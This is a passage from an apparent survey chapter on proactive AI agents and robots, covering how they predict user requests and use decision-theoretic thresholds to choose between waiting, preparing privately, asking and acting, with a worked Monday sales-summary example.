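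For each ingredient, the researchers recorded the number of glances, the length of the first glance, the total looking time, and whether it was the last ingredient the person had looked at. They trained a support vector machine, an older type of statistical classifier, on these features. It predicted the next ingredient correctly 76% of the time, on average 1.8 seconds before the person asked for it. Guessing the last ingredient the person looked at was right 65% of the time. When the researchers let the classifier abstain if no ingredient reached a probability of 0.5, it made a prediction for 71% of the requests and got 86% of those right.

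In *Anticipatory Robot Control for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, Huang and Mutlu (2016) then used the classifier in a robot arm that took smoothie orders from 24 people. Each person chose five fruits from a menu of 12. The robot combined its guesses from the last half-second, giving more weight to the newest. When its confidence in a fruit reached 0.36, it planned a movement towards that fruit. At 0.43, it carried out part of the movement, going further if it was more confident. It didn't grasp anything until the person spoke, so a wrong guess was easy to correct.

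The average time from the request to the grasp was 6.3 seconds when the robot acted on its predictions, compared with 8.8 seconds when it waited, even though it predicted only 56% of the requests correctly. It took 5.4 seconds when it was right and 7.4 when it was wrong, so even wrong predictions didn't slow it down on average. About half of the wrong predictions were for a neighbouring fruit, so the arm had already moved most of the way. Acting early can therefore be worthwhile at fairly low accuracy if the action is easy to reverse and a near miss still helps.

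Part of the fall in accuracy from 76% to 56% came from the equipment. In a check before the task, the system correctly identified which fruit a person was looking at only 81% of the time. In 26 of the 53 failures, it also had no record of the person looking at the fruit they then asked for. Some participants may have chosen that fruit during the previous request. Eight participants preferred the robot that anticipated them, and two preferred the one that waited. One of the two found it "freaky" that the robot could almost guess what they wanted, and the other had seen the robot set off in the wrong direction.

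This method uses no record of past orders, so a change of routine does it little harm. But the robot could miss even a very predictable order, because a regular who has mango every day may order without looking at the menu.

### Starting before the sentence ends

The four hand-picked gaze features are now mostly of historical interest. Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. These models normally wait for the whole instruction before acting. When the user speaks the instruction, this wait takes up about 55% of the total time in LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks.

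*Premover* (Park, Jeong and Gong, 2026) adds a small module that lets such a robot start earlier, without changing the underlying model. One part of the module scores each patch of the camera image by how well it matches the words so far. The other part, a "readiness gate", estimates whether those words are enough to start on. To train the gate, the researchers had a language model mark the earliest word in each instruction that identified the target and supported a first movement. The robot starts once the gate's score passes a threshold at two successive updates.

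Sometimes the robot has heard only enough of an instruction to start the task. For example, it may know from the first few words that it has to pick up a tomato, but not yet where the tomato should go. Premover can then predict movements for several candidate regions of the image and carry out only the opening movements common to all of them. Similarly, an office agent could run a database query needed for both the table and chart versions of the sales summary.

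On a real robot arm with spoken instructions, Premover cut the average time for five simple tasks to 49.7 seconds, from 60.5 when the robot waited. It succeeded in 86% of trials, against 81% for waiting, but with 100 trials each, that difference could easily be chance. Starting too early was slower than waiting and succeeded less often. The robot averaged 65.5 seconds with 66% success when it started immediately, and 76.8 seconds with 55% success when it started as soon as it heard the target noun.

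The gains were smaller in simulation. On LIBERO, the time fell from 8.17 to 7.49 seconds, and success was almost unchanged at 97.6% against 97.9%. The nearly 11 seconds saved on the real robot probably didn't all come from the early start, because speaking a short instruction doesn't take that long. Park and colleagues suggest that the image scores may also have improved the robot's movements.

Unlike the smoothie robot, Premover can't move before the user speaks. It also assumes that the speaker won't change their mind halfway through a request. If someone says "put the red cup, no, the blue cup, on the shelf", the robot may already be reaching for the red one. The researchers leave that case to future work.

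### Habits that repeat by the hour

The main evidence for predicting requests hours or days ahead is the user's history. In *Query-Less*, Song and Guo (2016) tried to predict which searches a person would repeat, and at what hour of the day. They used three months of logs from about a million users of a commercial search engine. One user in their examples looked up Tesla's share price at around eight most mornings, searched for free games at about seven in the evening, and went to Facebook at all hours.

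Song and Guo first grouped related searches into tasks, then scored how predictable each task was:

predictability = exp(Σ p(t) log p(t)) + λ log n

Here p(t) is the share of the task's searches that fall in hour t of the day, and n is the total number of searches. The first term equals 1 if the person always searches in the same hour, and 1/24 if they search equally often in every hour. The second term is larger for a longer record, and λ sets its weight. They discarded the least predictable 5% of tasks. Putting these back into the training data lowered both accuracy measures by more than 7%.

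Forecasting the remaining searches as a time series failed because the series consists almost entirely of zeros. The Tesla task, for example, was active in four of the 60 hours that Song and Guo plotted. They instead used a small neural network to predict, for each hour separately, whether a person would repeat a task. Its inputs included the day of the week and how often the person had clicked on results for similar searches in the same hour over the past day, week, month and three months. They also included the task's autocorrelation, which measures how closely a series resembles a copy of itself shifted in time. A daily habit produces a peak at a shift of 24 hours, and the Monday summary would produce one at 168 hours.

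When the best version predicted that the user would repeat the task in a given hour, it was right 62% of the time (its precision), and it caught 73% of all repeats (its recall). That is good for such a rare event, since predicting a repeat in every hour would have been right only 4% of the time. The time-series models reached about 30% precision and 34% recall.

That best version learned from many users first and then adjusted to each person. Without the adjustment, it reached 52% precision and 68% recall. Models that learned from one person alone did worse, with 46% precision and 47% recall, because most people's records were too short. After three Mondays with a new user, an agent has little evidence about that person, but training on how thousands of others prepare for weekly meetings may help it predict what the user will ask for.

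Song and Guo wanted to improve the cards that assistants showed people before they searched, such as those in Google Now and Microsoft's Cortana, which have both been discontinued. *ProAgentBench* (2026), a test for language-model agents, treats timing as they did, as a yes-or-no prediction, and bases it on a sequence of timestamped snapshots of the user's activity. The agent then decides in a separate step what help to offer.

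### Household routines

In *Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling*, Patel and Chernova (2022) studied the same problem for a robot that fetches things before its user asks. Crossing a house takes time, so the robot has to predict minutes or hours ahead. Their model takes the time and the current location of every object and predicts where each one will be ten minutes later, without needing to recognise what the person is doing. Feeding its predictions back into the model extends the forecast.

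Researchers tested the model on five simulated households, built from people's accounts of when and how they do various activities. After training on 50 days of data and forecasting 30 minutes ahead, the model sent 40.5% of the objects the person was about to use to the right place and 3.8% to the wrong one. It left the other 55.7% where they were. An older method called FreMEn, which relies mainly on the times at which objects were in each place before, got 29.4% right and 15.3% wrong.

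If someone eats breakfast early, a robot that relies only on the time of day may put their bowl back in the cupboard while they are still using it, because the bowl is normally there at that hour. Patel and Chernova's model also uses the fact that the bowl is out, which usually means it will go to the sink next. The model still has no information about the meal itself, so the robot may clear the table too soon if someone eats unusually slowly.

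Forecasts became more accurate as the window grew to about 40 minutes, because small timing errors matter less in a wider window, but they got worse beyond that. For the Monday summary, predicting "before the meeting" is likewise easier than predicting "at 9:05", and usually just as useful. Patel and Chernova's model would still struggle with the Monday habit because the longest cycle in its representation of time is one day, so it represents 9:05 on Monday and 9:05 on Thursday identically.

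Its successor, *Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance* (Patel, Prakash and Chernova, 2023), uses the history of the day as well as the present moment. For example, a person who ate breakfast two hours ago is unlikely to eat it again, even if it is still breakfast time. The model can also use labels for the person's current activity. On three simulated households with more variation, it raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.43 to 0.57.

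The new model did much better on regular habits than on irregular ones. In one household, the time the person used toothpaste had a standard deviation of five minutes, and every method scored 0.97. When start times had a standard deviation of over an hour, the new model scored only 0.43. Patel and colleagues found that in many of these cases nothing in the data indicated what the person would do, so a better model wouldn't have helped.

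The robot can therefore ask questions. It calculates how much the answer to each possible question would reduce its uncertainty on average, and asks the best one only if that reduction passes a threshold. If someone has dinner at any time between six and eight, the robot might ask whether they will be eating soon. It asked about 18% of the time, which raised the score for irregular habits from 0.43 to 0.49 and the overall score from 0.57 to 0.60. That is a small gain for so many questions, especially as the simulated user always answered correctly and never got annoyed.

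### When the routine changes

The simulated households never change their routines, so these results can't show how long the robot would keep setting out breakfast for someone who has started working nights. In the Monday example, suppose the company abolishes the sales meeting after the 20 recorded Mondays. If the agent counts all Mondays equally, it will still put the probability of a request at 16 out of 24, or 67%, after four Mondays without one.

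The agent could give recent Mondays more weight. If the weight of each record halves every four weeks, the estimate after four Mondays without a request is about 39% (assuming the earlier Mondays without one were spread evenly). But the estimate would also fall when the habit hasn't changed. A three-week holiday would cut it from 80% to about 47%, unless the agent leaves out weeks when the calendar shows the user was away.

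Song and Guo partly avoid this choice by using counts over a day, a week, a month and three months, which react to change at different speeds. When they added their inputs to an assistant that ranked cards, the most useful was the number of clicks in the same hour of the previous day. That number will drop almost at once when a daily habit stops. A weekly habit gives only one observation a week, so any method based on counting will take several weeks to detect that it has ended.

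A single email saying "no more Monday meetings" would be better evidence that a regular Monday request has ended than a month of silence. Language models can use that email, which older predictors couldn't. For instance, one of the comparison systems in *ProActor* (2026) prompts a language model to reason about the conversation, then output possible actions and whether each is ready to trigger. Counts of past requests are still useful. They take almost no computation, and an agent can put "asked on 16 of the last 20 Mondays, usually by 9:15" in the model's prompt next to the email.

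### Requests that wait for an event

Some requests have no usual time. A user might want their slides sent to a client once the manager approves them, which could happen in an hour or next week. Psychologists call the ability to remember to do something later *prospective memory*. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Pro-Memory, a version of this ability for language-model agents.

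If the user has said "send the slides after approval", sending them isn't proactive by the stricter definition in the opening section, because the user chose the trigger. But Pro-Memory can also store goals that it infers from good evidence of a need, and the timing problem is the same for stated and inferred goals.

Ordinary memory systems look up past information that resembles the current situation, but resemblance is a poor guide to when an agent should act. A message about revising the slides closely resembles the stored request, yet the agent should still wait. It should act when the approval arrives, even if that is a one-word reply that hardly resembles the request.

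Pro-Memory therefore keeps a list of pending intentions. Each entry records a goal, whether it is one-off or recurring, any condition for acting that the evidence supports, and links to the messages behind it. When something new happens, a language model compares it with the relevant entries and their evidence. It can decide to act, look up a missing fact, or wait. It can also conclude that someone has already met the goal or that the user has withdrawn it. The agent chooses the exact action only when it is time to act, since the best way to send the slides may have changed by then. After acting on a one-off intention, it removes the entry so that a second message about the approval doesn't make it send the slides again.

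One of the tests, PM-Bench, simulates seven days with 80 decision points at which the agent can act. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pro-Memory missed 25% of the scheduled tasks, compared with 38% for ordinary retrieval and 57% with no added memory. Pro-Memory made 10 false alarms per 100 decision points, and ordinary retrieval made 21. Better recall of the past can also make an agent's timing worse. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, adding ordinary retrieval increased false alarms from 58 to 75 per 100 decision points, while Pro-Memory reduced them to eight.

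In one test case, the agent was supposed to call an insurance desk at a set time, but then a cancellation arrived. Pro-Memory dropped the task. Two other memory systems had proposed the call too early, when related messages came in, and one of them proposed it again after the cancellation.

Pro-Memory was less impressive on ProactiveBench, where the agent has no list of scheduled tasks and must infer what someone needs from a record of their activity. It beat the other memory systems there too, but with Sonnet 4.5 the automated judge rejected 39% of its proposals. It is also unclear how much the central idea contributed. When Bei and colleagues made the system discard its pending intentions at each new event, its combined score on PM-Bench fell by only about two points out of 100. Removing the links to the supporting messages lowered the score by more than eight points with Haiku 4.5.

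An agent that waits for an event copes well when a routine shifts. If it aims to have the sales summary ready half an hour before the meeting, it doesn't have to relearn the schedule when the meeting moves from Monday to Tuesday. But it fails when it can't observe the event. If the manager approves the slides in the corridor, the agent will keep waiting, and it won't know the approval is overdue unless it also estimates how long approvals usually take.

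## Deciding whether to wait, prepare, ask or act

An agent that estimates an 80% chance of a request still has to decide what to do. Horvitz worked out a rule for this while building LookOut, a Microsoft Outlook add-on that helped people schedule meetings. Whenever the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or make an appointment. It then did nothing, asked whether they wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in its best guess.

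### The threshold for acting

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz started from four possible outcomes. The agent either acts or waits, and the user either wants the action or doesn't. Each outcome has some value u to the user. If p is the request probability, the expected values are

EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

EU(wait) = p × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(wait, unwanted)

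On a graph with p along the bottom, both are straight lines. Acting is worse at the left edge, where the user certainly doesn't want it, and better at the right edge, where they certainly do. The lines cross at the *action threshold*, p*, above which acting has the higher expected value. Setting the two equations equal gives

p* = C / (B + C)

B is what the user gains from the action if they want it, u(act, wanted) − u(wait, wanted). C is what they lose from it if they don't want it, u(wait, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). The formula gives the earlier thresholds of 9% for offering a finished draft (1/11) and 83% for emailing the whole team (60/72). The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to B, so the user doesn't need to know the exact value of either.

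The threshold depends on the situation. An unwanted calendar window bothers people more when they are deep in another task, so C and the threshold rise. It bothers them less on a large screen, where it covers less of what they are reading. If they are in a hurry, going without help is worse for them, so B rises and the threshold falls.

Horvitz then added the option of asking. A needless question is usually less annoying than a needless action, but asking first is less helpful than simply doing the right thing. This normally produces two thresholds, one between waiting and asking and a higher one between asking and acting. LookOut came with default values, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. It also tried to make bad questions less annoying. If the user ignored one, the animated character that asked it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

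### Four options on a Monday morning

Preparing privately is a fourth option. Suppose the options for the Monday summary have the following invented values, in minutes of the user's time. A mistaken email does less harm here than in the opening example.

- Waiting for the user to ask is worth 0, and the other values are relative to it.
- Writing a private draft is worth 6p − 0.5(1 − p). It saves six minutes if the user asks, and otherwise wastes computing time worth half a minute.
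- Asking "shall I send the summary?" is worth 10p − 2. The question costs two minutes of attention whatever the answer, and a yes lets the agent do the whole job, which saves ten.
- Sending the summary to the team unasked is worth 10p − 20(1 − p).

The best option changes at three values of p. Drafting beats waiting once 6.5p exceeds 0.5, at about 0.08. Asking beats drafting once 10p − 2 exceeds 6.5p − 0.5, at about 0.43. Sending beats asking once the expected loss from a mistake, 20(1 − p), falls below the two minutes the question takes, at 0.90.

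| Situation | Request probability | Draft | Ask | Send | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user is on holiday | 5% | −0.2 | −1.5 | −18.5 | Wait |
| No request by 9:15, no calendar | 50% | 2.8 | 3.0 | −5.0 | Ask |
| Start of the day, no calendar | 80% | 4.7 | 6.0 | 4.0 | Ask |
| Start of a working Monday, with calendar | 94% | 5.6 | 7.4 | 8.2 | Send |

If the agent has only the Monday record, it should ask at the start of the day, when the probability of a request is 80%. If it hasn't asked by 9:15, when the probability has fallen to 50%, it should still ask, although preparing a draft is nearly as good. Sending is only two minutes worse than asking at 80%, but much worse at 50%.

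Using the calendar to count only working Mondays raises the estimate to 16 requests in 17 weeks, just enough to justify sending. The earlier small-sample correction lowers it to 17 out of 19, or 89%, which makes asking slightly better again.

A user who wants the summary saves ten minutes whether the agent asks first or sends it without asking, so that saving doesn't affect the choice. If asking takes Q minutes and a wrong send wastes L minutes, sending is better only when p is above 1 − Q/L. If a wrong send wastes 200 minutes, perhaps because the mailing list includes a client, the threshold rises to 99%, and the agent should ask even when p is 94%.

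### When more evidence is worth the wait

So far, waiting has been worth nothing because the agent decided only once, at 8:30. An agent that can decide again later has another reason to wait, since it may learn something in the meantime.

Suppose we take the Monday record at face value, and that checking the calendar takes no time and has no downside. On 17 of the 20 Mondays, the agent would find the user at work and send the summary, which is worth 8.2 minutes. On the other three, it would find them on holiday and do nothing. The average is 7 minutes, compared with 6 for asking without checking, so checking the calendar is worth one minute per Monday.

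Now suppose the calendar is offline until 8:45. By then, the user has already asked on two of the 20 Mondays, so the agent can no longer act first on those days. Three more are holidays. On the remaining 15, the probability of a request is 14 out of 15, so sending is worth 8 minutes. The average over all 20 Mondays is 6 minutes, the same as asking at 8:30, so the 15-minute delay cancels the entire benefit of checking the calendar.

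The agent can do better by writing a draft at 8:30 while it waits. The draft saves six minutes on the two mornings with an early request and wastes half a minute on each of the three holidays, which brings the average to about 6.5. An agent can therefore often prepare while it waits, even though the table lists the two as alternatives.

Evidence that can't change the decision isn't worth waiting for. If the calendar could only move the estimate between 50% and 80%, the agent would ask in either case. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, apply the same reasoning to the agent's own thinking time. Their agent makes quick estimates of two probabilities, that the user needs help and that they would accept it. It intervenes if the probability of acceptance is at least

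F / (F + n × M)

where F is the cost of a false alarm, M is the cost of missing a need, and n is the probability that the user needs help. When n is 1, this has the same form as Horvitz's threshold. If the estimate falls close to the threshold, the agent goes through a slower round of reasoning before it decides. Otherwise it skips this step, because more thought probably wouldn't change the outcome.

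On ProactiveBench, the test of inferred needs mentioned earlier, 23% of this agent's interventions were unwanted, compared with 50% for an older model trained for the same task. That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the newer language model underlying the agent had a rate of only 27% before training. But training also reduced the share of needs missed from about a quarter to 1%.

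### A decision model with limits

Tang and colleagues combine these ideas in a constrained partially observable Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, an agent makes a series of choices, each of which affects the situation it faces next. This one is "partially observable" because the agent can't see everything that matters, and "constrained" because some choices are forbidden however good they look.

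The situation has five parts: the state of the task, the user's goals and preferences, whether they need something and how urgently, whether they have attention to spare, and the long-term outcomes they would endorse. The agent usually has to infer most of these, so it assigns a probability to each possible situation and updates these probabilities as it observes more and sees how the user reacts.

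The agent first discards any action that the user hasn't authorised, however high its expected value, and any action whose chance of causing a severe loss is above a fixed cap. It then picks the remaining action with the highest total value, which is the immediate benefit to the task plus the long-term benefit to the user, minus the burden of interruptions and questions and the harm from mistakes and lost privacy. Staying silent is always authorised, and its value includes the chance to step in later, so the agent stays silent unless another action has a higher total value.

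Unlike an expected loss, the cap on severe losses can't be offset by a large benefit. Suppose the agent may not take any action with more than a 1% chance of wasting over 100 minutes of the user's time. If a wrong send would waste 200 minutes and the request probability is 94%, the agent can't send, because there is a 6% chance that the send is wrong. This holds even if a correct send would save the user a week.

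The model also sets limits on things like interruptions. If the user will accept only a few questions a day, one way to enforce that limit is to add a penalty to each question and raise it until the agent asks few enough. In the Monday example, asking is never the best option if a question counts as a loss of more than about 3.4 minutes. As the probability rises, the agent would then switch directly from drafting to sending at about 0.83. An agent that avoids questions to spare its user's attention may therefore take more risks.

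Tang and colleagues also show when a fixed probability threshold fails. It works if the value of intervening depends only on how likely the need is, but two cases with the same probability can differ in how well the agent would do the job. Suppose there is a 94% chance that the user wants the summary, but one summary in ten has a wrong figure, and sending a wrong summary is as bad as sending an unwanted email. The value of sending falls from 8.2 minutes to 5.4. A private draft is still worth 5.6 minutes if its six-minute saving already accounts for the time the user spends checking it, so drafting becomes the best choice. Asking doesn't help much here, because a user who says yes could still get a wrong figure.

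Tang and colleagues offer the model as a way to analyse proactive agents, and don't assume that existing agents solve it. Many of the predictors described earlier estimate only whether a need exists, but under this model an agent needs other quantities as well to decide whether to wait, prepare, ask or act.

### Helping before the goal is clear

The Monday calculation involves only one possible request, but often the agent is fairly sure that the user wants something and doesn't know what. An *assistance game* formally models this situation. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game in which a human and a robot are both rewarded according to the human's goals, but only the human knows those goals at the start. The robot has to help while learning about those goals from what the human does. *AssistanceZero* (2025) is an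 attempt to solve such games at scale.

In 2020, Rohin Shah and colleagues compared this approach with a more common one, in which a system first works out what people want and then acts on its conclusion. Shah explained the argument on the podcast TalkRL using the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. She is at the office and can't be reached, and the robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, so any guess is likely to be wrong. But all three pies have the same crust, so the robot can make that, wait until Alice comes home, ask her about the filling and then finish the pie.

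A system that learns first and acts afterwards can't make that plan, because its actions can't depend on an answer it expects to get later. Shah and colleagues' robot treats the question as one more step in the plan, which also affects what it asks. A household robot that only tried to learn its owner's preferences might ask when they like to eat dinner, what colour they would paint the house, and where they would hide if aliens landed, because each answer reveals something about those preferences. A robot that also considers what it will be doing can ask about dinner and postpone the question about aliens until a landing seems likely.

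The robot can also learn without asking. If it sees someone collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl straight away instead of watching the whole recipe and helping only next time.

An office agent can prepare by doing the work that every likely request needs. If the user might want last week's sales by product, by region or by customer, the agent can run the database query that all three share and leave the choice of layout until the user asks. Similarly, when LookOut couldn't identify the day of a proposed meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week instead of guessing a date.

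The argument is persuasive when the likely goals share a harmless first step. It is less helpful in other cases, such as when a user may want to accept or decline an invitation, because sending part of a reply serves neither goal. The agent also still needs to estimate whether Alice wants a pie at all, since the crust is wasted if she has already eaten.

In principle, finding the best strategy in an assistance game requires the robot to track the probability of every goal the human might have, which takes far too much computation in any realistic setting. Shah and colleagues asked how an ideal agent would behave but left open how to build one. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) has since provided the first learning algorithms with proven efficiency for games that the same human and assistant play repeatedly. The researchers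 measure how far the pair's total reward falls short of what the best joint strategy would have earned in hindsight. In their version of the game, the human knows something about the state of the world and the assistant sees only the human's actions. This is a reasonable model of a colleague who watches you work but can't read your mail, but an agent with access to everything on the screen is in a rather different position.

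### When a question still helps

An agent should ask a question only if some answer would change what it does. If there is an 80% chance that the user will request a summary, the agent's best option without asking is to draft it privately, which is worth 4.7 minutes. If the agent knew the answer, it would send the summary when the user wanted it and do nothing otherwise, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 minutes on average. The answer is worth the difference of 3.3 minutes, which is more than the two minutes lost by asking.

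In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models do this calculation during a conversation. The model lists the things the user might want, with a probability for each, and drafts several multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. For each question, it simulates the possible answers and estimates how much each would improve its final choice. It asks the best question if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise acts.

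The researchers tested the method on guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, recommending flights and shopping from vague instructions. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty per question. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. Unlike the new method, they needed new settings for each task. However, the new method requires a value for a right answer, and it looks only one question ahead.

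Dong and colleagues' agents asked all their questions before acting. An agent that asks in the middle of a long job may already have done work that the answer will undo. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They gave four language models 84 tasks, each missing a piece of information, and didn't let the models ask questions. Partway through, a simulated user supplied the missing piece, for example by saying "By the way, I should have mentioned" and then giving the format. The researchers varied the timing from 10% to 90% of the steps the model normally needed with full instructions.

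The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, depending on when the answer came. "Goal" means that the model lacked information about what to produce, and "input" means that it lacked information about which data to use.

| Missing information | Never | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | From the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tool-use tasks | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
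| Input, short tool-use tasks | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, code repair | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, code repair | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

In the short tool-use tasks, learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start. Learning it 30% of the way through gave only about a quarter of the benefit, and learning it 70% of the way through gave none. Learning about the input very late seems to have done harm.

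In Gulati and colleagues' code repair tests, an answer about the goal raised the success rate from 46% to 71% even when it came 90% of the way through. This result doesn't support their general conclusion that questions about the goal help little after the first tenth of a job, and that asking any question in the second half is worse than asking none. The late answer helped partly because some repairs normally took a single step, so all five timings tested fell at the same moment. Revising code may also be easier than undoing a chain of tool calls. Each result covers only 18 to 28 combinations of model and task, so differences of a few points mean little. In a third set of tasks, based on office work, the models usually failed even with full instructions, and the timing of goal information made no reliable difference.

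Gulati and colleagues' explanation is more useful than the percentages. An answer can't be worth more than its value at the start multiplied by the share of the work that doesn't yet depend on it. If 30 of an agent's first 40 steps assumed calendar quarters and the user meant fiscal quarters, only 10 of those steps survive the correction. This also reconciles their advice to ask early with Shah's advice to make the crust first. The crust doesn't depend on the filling, so the robot loses nothing by making it before asking about the filling, but it should ask before it starts peeling apples.

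Models don't seem to time their questions this way on their own. In 300 office sessions in which models could ask questions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 3% of its sessions and Claude in 11%, so asking more often and slightly earlier wasn't enough to produce better results. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

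For the Monday summary, the agent should find out whether the user wants the old or the new sales divisions before it runs the query. It can ask about the chart's colours at the end, or not at all.

### How far to trust the calculation

Every calculation in this section needs values for the outcomes, and someone has to make them up. Dong and colleagues value a correct diagnosis at ten times a correct guess of an animal. Xie and colleagues, who built the PASK meeting assistant, take the benefit of helping and subtract the harm of interrupting multiplied by a single weight. Although the weight is easy to adjust, it is hard to justify any particular value for it.

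Small changes in these values can move the thresholds a lot. If a question takes two minutes of the person's time, the agent should ask when the request probability is between 43% and 90%. The range widens to 14–95% if the question takes one minute, and narrows to 71–85% if it takes three. Few people could say whether a question on a Monday morning takes one minute of their time or three.

This matters less for the milder options, because the two best options have almost the same value near a threshold. At 50%, for example, an agent that drafts when it should have asked loses only a quarter of a minute. The values matter much more when one of the options can do serious harm. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that even slightly wrong assumptions about a person's goals can make an assistant actively harmful. It develops an alternative in which the assistant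 increases the person's influence over what happens next, without trying to work out what they want.

A carefully derived threshold can also do worse than a simple one if the probabilities are poor. Fu and colleagues compared three versions of their threshold using uncalibrated estimates of need, so needs estimated at 80% weren't necessarily real 80% of the time. A simple cut-off of 0.5 got an F1 score of 0.81. A threshold calculated only from how bad false alarms and missed needs would be got 0.47, because it missed more than 60% of the needs. One that also took the estimated need into account got 0.70.

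Good calibration isn't enough. An agent without a calendar that predicts an 80% chance of a request every Monday may be perfectly calibrated over the 20 recorded weeks, but it still bothers the user on holiday. An agent that checks thousands of moments and acts only on those it scores above 90% will also pick out many whose scores are too high by chance. Because of this selection effect, its estimates will look worse for the moments when it acts than for all moments together.

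Overconfidence does the most harm when the agent is deciding whether to send. Suppose it estimates a 99.5% chance that a send is wanted when the true figure is 95%, and a wrong send wastes 200 minutes. It sends, which loses half a minute on average, when asking would have saved 7.5 minutes. Telling those two probabilities apart takes a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that fewer than one send in 100 is unwanted, the agent would need about 300 correct predictions in a row, which would take nearly six years at one prediction every Monday.

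Rare disasters are even harder to learn about from experience. Suppose one send in 1,000 leaks confidential figures to a competitor, and each leak does as much harm as losing 10,000 minutes. The average loss from leaks is then ten minutes per send, which is more than the 8.2 minutes that sending was worth on a working Monday. But the agent has a 74% chance of making 300 sends without a leak, so it would probably conclude from its own record that sending was safe.

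Tang and colleagues' cap on severe losses is meant for such cases, and it stops a large benefit from outweighing a small chance of disaster. But the agent still has to estimate that chance, which is the number it knows least about. A 1% cap would allow the action in this example, because the chance of a leak is only 0.1%. If an agent takes 100 independent actions, each with a 1% chance of a severe loss, the chance of at least one such loss is 63%, so the agent also needs a limit on the total risk across its actions.

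The agent could instead keep asking about actions that might do great harm, however well things have gone so far. Gulati and colleagues cite a proof by Benjamin Plaut and colleagues that, in the general case, an agent must keep asking for help at a steady rate or risk catastrophe. Asking about the Monday email would take two minutes of the user's time each week.

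## Preparing work in advance and choosing when to show it

Drafting the Monday summary privately does the least harm if the prediction is wrong. In the earlier example, it was therefore worthwhile at a request probability of only 8%, while asking required 43% and sending required 90%.

The agent can also write the draft first and decide later when to show it. It can finish the summary at 8:00, then choose whether to show it at 8:05, just before the meeting, or only if the user asks. The agent wastes computing time if it prepares the wrong thing, but it interrupts someone if it shows its work at the wrong time.

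### Where to spend idle time

An agent can usually think of more things to prepare than it has time for. Horvitz (2001), in *Principles and applications of continual computation*, worked out how it should choose among them. *Continual computation* means using idle time to work on problems that may arrive later. An early paper on the idea, *Continual Computation Policies for Utility-Directed Prefetching* (1998), applied it to web browsing, where a system can use spare network time to download parts of documents the user may open next.

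Suppose an agent has ten idle minutes before the next request. There is a 60% chance the user will want the sales summary, which takes four minutes to produce, and a 30% chance they will want a forecast, which takes 20. If the agent has only partly finished the requested job when the request comes, it continues from where it stopped.

| Order of work | Minutes on summary | Minutes on forecast | Average waiting time saved |
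|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast first | 0 | 10 | 3.0 minutes |
| Summary first | 4 | 6 | 4.2 minutes |

The agent should start with the summary, because each minute of work on it saves 0.6 minutes of waiting on average, compared with 0.3 for the forecast. Multiplying each probability by the total time the job takes gives 2.4 minutes for the summary and 6 for the forecast, but this overstates what the agent can save by starting with the forecast, which it can't finish in ten minutes. Horvitz proved that if the aim is to minimise waiting, the agent should finish the work for the most likely request before starting on the next most likely, however long each takes. The agent doesn't need exact probabilities, as long as it can rank them.

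The order can change if waiting for one thing is worse than waiting for another. If the user needs the forecast during a client call, a minute's delay might do three times as much harm as a minute's delay to the summary. The agent should then multiply each probability by the harm per minute of delay. The forecast scores 0.9 and the summary 0.6, so the agent should prepare the forecast first.

Partly finished work can also be useful. The first few minutes on a summary might produce the figures, while the next few only improve the formatting. Horvitz showed that when returns diminish like this, the agent should always work on whichever job currently offers the largest expected gain per second. It might get the figures for the summary, start the forecast, and come back to the formatting later.

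This rule can fail when preparation is worthless below some minimum. Suppose the user needs the 20-minute forecast within five minutes of asking. The agent must then do at least 15 minutes of the work in advance, and doing only ten doesn't help. Shahaf and Horvitz (2009), in *Investigations of Continual Computation*, pointed out that choosing among such jobs is a knapsack problem, which means fitting the most valuable set of items into a limited space. Good approximate methods exist, and in their simulations one came close to the best answer in a fraction of a second.

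They also considered jobs that share steps, like the three versions of the sales summary in the previous section, which all need the same database query. The agent should add up the probabilities of all the jobs that need a step. If the three versions have probabilities of 30%, 30% and 20%, the query has an 80% chance of being useful, so the agent should run it before working on any of the layouts.

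Shahaf and Horvitz tested continual computation in a simulation of refreshing stored web pages, based on how often real pages changed. For most of the run, it produced 10–30% more value than refreshing pages only on demand, and the advantage was greater when idle periods were longer. At some points it did worse, because the computer was working on future pages when it should have been working on current ones. An agent that prepares ahead therefore needs to be able to drop that work as soon as a real request arrives.

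### Thinking before the question, and guessing the next step

Language models can use idle time to study material before anyone asks about it. Kevin Lin and colleagues called this *sleep-time compute* in a 2025 paper of that name. They split mathematics problems into a background text and a question, and gave the model the background first. The model worked out and wrote down facts that seemed likely to be useful, then used these notes to answer the question. With them, it needed about a fifth as much computation at question time to reach the same accuracy.

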